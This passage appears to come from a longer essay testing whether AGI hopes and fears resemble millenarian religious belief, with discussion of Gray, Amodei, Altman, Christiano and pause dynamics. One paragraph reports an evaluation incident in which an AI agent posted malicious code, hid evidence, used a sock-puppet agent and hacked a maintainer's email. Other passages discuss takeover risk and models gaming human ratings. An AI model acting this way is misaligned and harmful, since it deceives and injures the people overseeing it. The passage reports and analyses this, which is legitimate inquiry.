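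Many transhumanists reject the comparison. According to *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), Kurzweil called it "incorrect" because religions began before science and depend on faith. Hughes quotes a longer reply, probably by another believer in the singularity, which stresses that the outcome is uncertain, that people cause it, and that unbelievers face no punishment. The last point is a good one, but the first two are harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's insistence, also reported by Hughes, that technological trends have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. A supporter quoted in Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* says that the singularity will make gods redundant by creating "actual real powers based on science". He means this as a denial, but it gives the singularity a role that God used to fill, which Blumenberg called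 reoccupation.

### Gray on immortality and flawed machines

Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) traces the wish for scientific immortality through Victorian scholars who went to séances for evidence of an afterlife and Bolsheviks who hoped that science would one day raise the dead. One of these Bolsheviks, Leonid Krasin, helped to preserve Lenin's body. Kurzweil's speculation about using technology to resurrect his father closely resembles their hope. But the failure of séances is not evidence about whether gene therapy can slow ageing.

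In *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015), a book about freedom, Gray suggests that human beings are flawed machines. In a Vice interview about the book, *Through Flaws in the Machine, Robots May Develop "Souls"*, he says that robots might become conscious through their flaws, and that nobody will control the process. He welcomes this because he values the imperfections that Silicon Valley wants to remove. But he doesn't explain how a flaw would produce consciousness, and Moravec offers more of a mechanism.

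Gray has a better argument about jobs. Enthusiasts say that the new technology is unprecedented, but also that workers will find new jobs because they always have. Gray replies that if the change is unprecedented, we can't rely on the past for reassurance, and if it isn't, we have no reason to expect it to transform everything. An enthusiast could say that AI is new in some ways and familiar in others, but would then have to show that its effect on the labour market is one of the familiar ones.

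### The essays by Altman and Amodei

The heads of AI companies now make large promises too. In autumn 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays. Amodei's is harder to call millenarian, because he tries to avoid millenarianism. He criticizes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he leaves out mind uploading and space travel. But he still predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, curing most cancers and most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan.

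All of this would happen on earth. It would come soon after powerful AI does, though five or ten years of medical research isn't sudden. It would be collective in a broader sense than Cohn's, since nobody has to believe in AI to benefit, and Amodei thinks sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per head within a decade. The medical forecast isn't total, because people who live twice as long still die. It isn't miraculous either, since Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can do: physical processes take time, data may be lacking, some problems are inherently complex, people impose constraints, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Barkett objects that Amodei doesn't derive his figures from a model, and that he says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecast relies on miracles.

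Amodei comes closest to Cohn's sects when he writes about politics. He imagines an "eternal 1991", in which democracy has defeated authoritarianism for good. He says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". People can check a tendency against the historical record, but even a strong tendency wouldn't make its result eternal. Amodei is a prominent person who hopes AI will make a political gain permanent, even though Gray's critics could fairly say that hardly anyone believes such gains can't be lost. However, he also describes democracy as fragile and worth fighting for.

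Barkett argues that both men use the same four rhetorical moves, but doesn't try to show that either forecast is wrong. They disclaim the role of prophet and then take it on, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make their companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning them as businesses. Altman's essay has the plainest example of the second move. He lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, puts the Intelligence Age next, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". As Barkett points out, this hides the choices of particular firms and investors, who could have chosen differently.

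The third move is harder to attribute to Amodei, because his five limits do narrow his forecast, as Barkett partly admits. If admitting risk counts as another technique of persuasion, it is hard to see how any hopeful essay could avoid the charge. Altman also says that the path to the new age needs "human will", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new age is inevitable.

### Abundance without an end of history

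Lasch's objection doesn't depend on any of Cohn's marks. He attacked the promise of steady improvement, which doesn't require a last day. Altman makes this promise when he writes that in the future "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". People living in that future could say the same about their own grandchildren, and so on without end.

Growth can't go on for ever, even with superintelligence. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in a little over 1,000 years. The science writer Adam Becker similarly argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that exponential trends end. He adds that dreams of technological salvation let billionaires treat growing their businesses as a moral duty.

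But Lasch's objection doesn't apply equally to everything on Amodei's list. It fits ever-rising consumption much better than a cure for Alzheimer's, because people who want a cure want something definite, and getting it would satisfy that desire.

Lasch also cared about what people do all day. Altman dismisses worries about jobs by noting that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. But lamplighters who lost their jobs could look for other work. With AGI there may be little other work to find, and many people may have to live on what governments or the owners of the machines choose to give them. They might be rich by today's standards, but they would have lost the independence that Lasch valued.

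### Mathematics and conflicts of value

After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, one can no longer dismiss all these promises by saying that its powers are imaginary. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that AI had proved a long-open conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the proof, and human experts have read and understood it.

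This doesn't contradict Gray, who accepts that knowledge grows. In the 2015 Vice interview, he expected machines that diagnose better than doctors to become very common. He denies that more knowledge settles conflicts between values. Mathematics is a poor test of that claim because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, whereas no program can check whether a judge has struck the right balance between justice and mercy.

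Mathematicians now have a conflict of this kind. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that AI companies' race to solve famous ones harms mathematics, because its real goal is understanding. Their disagreement with the companies is about what mathematics is for, so another proof won't settle it.

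More intelligence could help people with conflicts of value even if it can't settle them. Cures would remove some conflicts. Doctors have to choose who gets a donated kidney, but they wouldn't have to if laboratories could grow kidneys. Greater wealth would make some compromises easier, since one group could gain without another losing, though it can't give everyone high status.

AI could also help people bargain. Suppose two parties disagree on two issues. The first would get 8 points of value from winning issue A and 2 from winning issue B, while the second would get 2 from A and 8 from B. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points. If each wins the issue it cares about more, each gets 8 without changing its values. An AI mediator could look for such trades across thousands of issues. Once it had found them all, any further gain for one side would be a loss for the other, and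 no amount of intelligence would show which side should give way.

Gray would add that people can use any such tool for the opposite purpose. He remembers people saying in the 1970s and 1980s that no country would dare commit a massacre that someone could film. Massacres continued, and he suggests that the Chinese authorities may even have used film of Tiananmen Square to frighten potential rebels. Unlike a camera, an AI mediator is useful only to people who would rather settle than fight. It could make their agreements better and perhaps longer-lasting, but it would do little for a conflict that one side thinks it can win.

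## Predictions of AI catastrophe as apocalyptic belief

Some of the people who expect most from AGI also think it could kill everyone. Critics who call the hopes millenarian usually explain the fears in the same way, as the same religious story with the opposite ending. The comparison is easy to make because the Last Judgment in the Christian story saves some people and damns the rest. On this view, someone who predicts extinction still believes that a godlike power will soon end history, but no longer expects it to save anyone.

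### One promised land

In a 2026 essay for Compact, Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, argues that "doomers" (people who fear advanced AI) and "boomers" (people who welcome it) disagree less than they seem to. He cites a speech in Washington in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, described a "San Francisco consensus" that AGI will arrive within three to five years and then extend its own abilities without human help. Schmidt called the danger the "eye of the needle" problem, in which people have to get through without killing everybody to reach "this promised land of AI". McGlynn says both camps believe in the promised land and differ only in how confident they are of getting there.

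McGlynn explains the agreement using an idea from Lewis Mumford, a twentieth-century American critic of technology. Mumford's "myth of the machine" is the belief that better technology by its nature makes human life better. McGlynn compares it to theodicy, the branch of theology that tries to account for evil without blaming God. Believers in the myth credit technology with the benefits and blame the harms on misuse, carelessness or workers who failed to adapt, so they never count all the harm that technology does. McGlynn finds the same habit in organisations that want to "realize the benefits while mitigating the risks" of AI.

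This fits Schmidt well, but not people who would give up AGI altogether, such as the activists who shackled themselves to OpenAI's headquarters in 2024 to demand a global ban. People can also want a benefit while limiting a risk, as anaesthetists do every day, without having faith in technology as such. Anyone who thinks AGI would probably kill people even if people handled it carefully has rejected the myth of the machine, because they blame the technology itself.

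McGlynn concludes that doom "has already arrived", because people now value speed and efficiency above older ideas of a good life. He points out that people in technologically advanced societies marry less and have fewer close friends, though he doesn't claim that technology clearly caused this. He may be describing a real loss, but it is not the same as extinction. A society could suffer both, and a society that adopts every new machine without asking what it is for is more likely to lose control of a dangerous machine.

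### Who gains from the fear

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that stories of extinction help sustain "deep hype" about AGI as much as stories of salvation do. Unlike ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and soon fades, deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise and investors stay interested. According to the paper, both kinds of story make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and let the people building it pose as humanity's guardians. The paper borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that distract people from present ones, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. It gives the example of Sam Altman, who warns about AGI while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, sells an identity system for a world full of AI.

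In *Conjuring the End*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz similarly describes doomers and techno-utopians as two sides of the same "quasi-spiritual coin" and says that venture capital backs both. In October 2024, the investment firm Founders Fund held an "Apocalypse Ball" and invited both camps.

A company's financial interest is a good reason to discount what it says about its own product, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still dangerous. *Deep Hype* also relies on the claim that AGI isn't technically feasible and always stays just out of reach. That claim was disputed in 2025 and is much harder to defend now that AI systems prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for years.

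Calling fears of AI religious can also serve a financial interest. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that told people to stop "freaking out" about AI, as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023). According to Aktagon's summary, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he describes the AI safety movement as a millenarian apocalypse cult and expects AI to bring a golden age for the arts, faster scientific discovery and less bloodshed in war. If a resemblance to millenarian belief discredits the fears, it also discredits these hopes. In his later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Schwarz discusses, Andreessen sets out a series of beliefs, names "The Enemy" and looks forward to "technological supermen".

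Andreessen's better argument is that AI is maths and code, never evolved to survive, and so doesn't want anything. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts a case from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. Whether or not it wanted anything in the human sense, it kept pursuing its goal when someone obstructed it. The incident fell far short of a takeover, but Andreessen's argument gives no reason to expect even this.

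### Gray's own view of AI

In *The human era is ending*, a review of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Gray (2023) declines to dismiss the fear of AI as one more apocalyptic myth, though he might have been expected to. Barrat's book warns of human extinction. Gray contrasts Barrat with Kurzweil and finds the echoes of religion "unmistakable". He admits that it is tempting to see a clash of rival apocalyptic myths, but he resists because he judges Barrat "rigorously empirical".

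Part of Barrat's case comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime code-breaker. In 1965 Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Gray adds Barrat's point that the designers of ChatGPT don't understand how its abilities developed. This is modest evidence, because it means only that nobody can rule the danger out, not that the danger is likely.

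Still, Gray makes an exception for Barrat. When he takes a prediction seriously, he considers the reasons for it and disregards its resemblance to religious belief. Liberals who believe in gradual improvement could fairly ask him to treat their belief the same way.

Gray went further in April 2026, writing in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* that AI systems are fast passing the point where people can understand or control them. But he doesn't expect a superintelligence to exterminate humanity. He thinks those who look to AI for salvation are searching for a substitute for the absent God of monotheism, and that the real danger is "a pantheon of contending gods", meaning AI systems that serve rival powers. A nuclear war fought at machine speed could kill billions, but it would also cut off the electricity and fresh water that data centres need, so Gray thinks it would be more likely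 to destroy the machines than the human species. He imagines survivors scavenging in the ruins, like characters in the Soviet science fiction novel *Roadside Picnic*.

Gray's objection to the idea of a single godlike mind is again about where the idea came from, and it doesn't answer Good's argument. If the best AI doubles its abilities every three months, a rival six months behind has only a quarter of them, and the absolute gap keeps growing, though rivals might close it by copying or stealing from the leader. Whether one system or several would dominate depends on factors like these, not on the idea's connection to monotheism. Gray took his own alternative from Homer, so a critic could just as unfairly dismiss it as a pagan myth.

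Gray thinks that knowledge grows while people get no better at living together, so he has grounds to rate the danger higher than a believer in progress would. Suppose that powerful AI brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If institutions learn from experience and halve that chance every ten years, the total risk over fifty years is about 18 per cent and hardly rises afterwards. If they learn nothing, it is about 40 per cent and keeps rising. Gray thinks that such learning is fragile, so he should expect a risk closer to 40 per cent. An obedient AI would not reassure him either, because the people it obeyed would be in conflict with each other.

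### Whether anyone could stop it

In 2023, after thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause, Gray wrote that there was "no chance of any pause". He reasoned that humanity doesn't exist as a collective agent, only as multitudes of people with conflicting values and purposes. In 2026 he repeated that there is no "we" that could halt AI development, since China and others would continue even if America or Europe stopped.

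OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. So competition doesn't force a company to keep training whatever happens, and Gray's 2023 sentence was too strong. But an eleven-day pause that OpenAI chose itself is little evidence of whether it would stop for a year while its rivals caught up.

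In September 2026 Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) describes the outcome of the November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. A signed treaty would show that the two rivals had found a common interest, but it would take years of compliance, with inspections, to show that they could keep to it when one of them feared falling behind.

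Gray moves too quickly from the true claim that humanity can't decide anything to the claim that nobody can stop AI. A treaty could succeed without turning humanity into an agent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. AI is a harder case, because those chemicals had substitutes and gave nobody a military advantage. Whether anyone can stop AI depends on how many companies and governments can build the most advanced systems, and on whether they can check up on each other.

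In a simple example, two companies compete for a prize worth 10. If only one races, it wins the prize. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both pause, they share the prize later and get 5 each. If either company races, there is a risk of an AI takeover, in which each company would lose 40. At a risk of 5 per cent, a company that races while its rival pauses can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, which is more than 5, so it has an incentive to race. At 20 per cent it can expect only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so it does better to pause too. But if its rival races at that level of risk, it still loses less by racing (−4) than by pausing (−8).

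At the higher risk, each company will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and neither has to act for humanity's sake. This is a problem for Gray's argument, because the more dangerous AI is, the more reason each competitor has to stop. He could answer that competitors must first believe in the danger, and that if there were twenty, one company that doubted it could restart the race.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, takes rivalry seriously without sharing Gray's fatalism. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He worries more that if the labs slowed down later with their present security, an adversary could steal their models and race ahead. Fixing that security could take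 six to twelve months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will come, but Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that both researchers think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is going to be necessary.

### How cheap a resemblance is

The blogger Scott Alexander jokingly showed how easy it is to find the end of the world in current events. In *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025), published on Astral Codex Ten, he matches the symbols of the Book of Revelation to AI companies. He links the Beast's seven heads to Anthropic's seven co-founders, and its ten horns to "decacorn", investors' term for a company worth over $10 billion. The Beast's heads bear names of blasphemy, so Alexander finds a blasphemous meaning in every co-founder's name. He puts the chance of such a name at 1 per cent, which makes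 the chance of seven in a row one in a hundred trillion.

The trick is the 1 per cent figure, which is too low for a search as loose as Alexander's. He looks for meanings in Hebrew, Greek, German, Persian and Gaelic, and he counts "Ben Mann" as "Son of Man". If such a search works for nine names out of ten, it will work for seven in a row almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). He never states a moral, but he begins with earlier readers who thought Revelation described their own times, including a tenth-century bishop who thought Pope John XV was the Antichrist and Russian Old Believers who thought it was Napoleon.

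Critics who compare the fear of AI to Revelation can similarly count an approaching disaster, a small group who see it coming and a chance of rescue as signs of apocalyptic belief. But an epidemiologist's warning of a pandemic in January 2020 would have had all three features. The resemblance would be evidence against a prediction only if it were much more common in false warnings than in true ones, and none of these critics has tried to show that.

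The long record of failed predictions that the world would end is a fairer objection, and it justifies some initial doubt. But nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the record could contain only failures. Most of those predictions also relied on scripture, and their failure gives little reason to doubt predictions based on other evidence.

### Telling a forecast from a myth

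It is more useful to ask how the predicted event is supposed to happen, by when, what would count against the prediction, and whether its proponents revise it when the evidence changes. Setting a date and revising it isn't enough on its own. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844, and when March passed, his followers settled on 22 October. They offered no mechanism that anyone could check in the meantime, and they gave up the first date only because it had passed.

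The forecasters of the AI Futures Project do better, because they reported evidence in both directions and changed their dates before the dates had passed. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the scenario's early predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave reasons for expecting faster progress, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

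Christiano's warning also does fairly well. He gave it in Toronto in November 2026, in a lecture series named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano called the risk of this within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. On a podcast a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

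Christiano also explains how a catastrophe could happen. Developers train AI to produce answers that people rate highly, which is different from training it to want what people want, and the systems learn to game the ratings. As AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, it could outgrow human supervision before anyone solves this problem. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

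It is harder to identify evidence that would count against Christiano. If a reader gives equal credence to his 10 per cent and a sceptic's 1 per cent, then after a year without a takeover the reader should still give Christiano 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. A year without superintelligence would be stronger evidence against him. If the sceptic had put the chance of superintelligence at 5 per cent, the reader's credence in Christiano would fall to about 41 per cent. If the labs slow down and no catastrophe follows, he can say that the warning worked. The same difficulty arises in the story of Jonah, where Nineveh repents and the destruction he predicted does not happen.

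The earlier steps are therefore the best ones to check, and they gave Christiano his reasons to revise his forecast. In 2023 he had put the overall chance of a takeover at 22 per cent. Constantin reports that his recent reasons include hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and a finding about Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody slows down.

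Others dispute particular steps. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, backs away from his earlier endorsement of METR's finding. He thinks computing power for experiments probably helped drive the acceleration, and points out that the finding concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything, because it may require data that is slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. Evidence could settle disagreements like these, and some should arrive within a year or two.

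The theory of deep hype explains Christiano poorly, since he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and says AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now. A critic could answer that even a call to stop advertises the product's power. But if calls to build AI and calls to stop both count as hype, the theory itself has trouble with the third question.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, is openly theological. He gave closed lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and took the subject to Rome in March 2026. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, are hostile to him and reconstruct his ideas largely from his earlier writings, so any judgment of those ideas is provisional. They say he fears a single world government and uses "the Antichrist" to name a range of enemies, above all China.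 He draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who was preoccupied with the *katechon*, a mysterious force in one of Saint Paul's letters that holds the Antichrist back.

On this account, Thiel's prediction fails the test, though he may not mean it as a forecast. It has no date, and almost anyone can be the Antichrist or the *katechon*. Christian writers first identified the *katechon* with the Roman Empire, and Schmitt found it in an Austrian emperor and a Czech president. Cesarale and Pasquinelli say that Thiel's candidates for the Antichrist include environmental movements and coronavirus researchers. If one candidate turns out to be harmless, a believer can move on to the next, so no event could count against the prediction.

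Part of his worry makes sense without the theology. An authority strong enough to halt AI everywhere might also be strong enough to oppress everyone, and people who want a global ban need to explain how they would prevent that. Gray doesn't expect such an authority to emerge soon, so he has less reason to fear it, but also less hope that anyone will bring AI under control.
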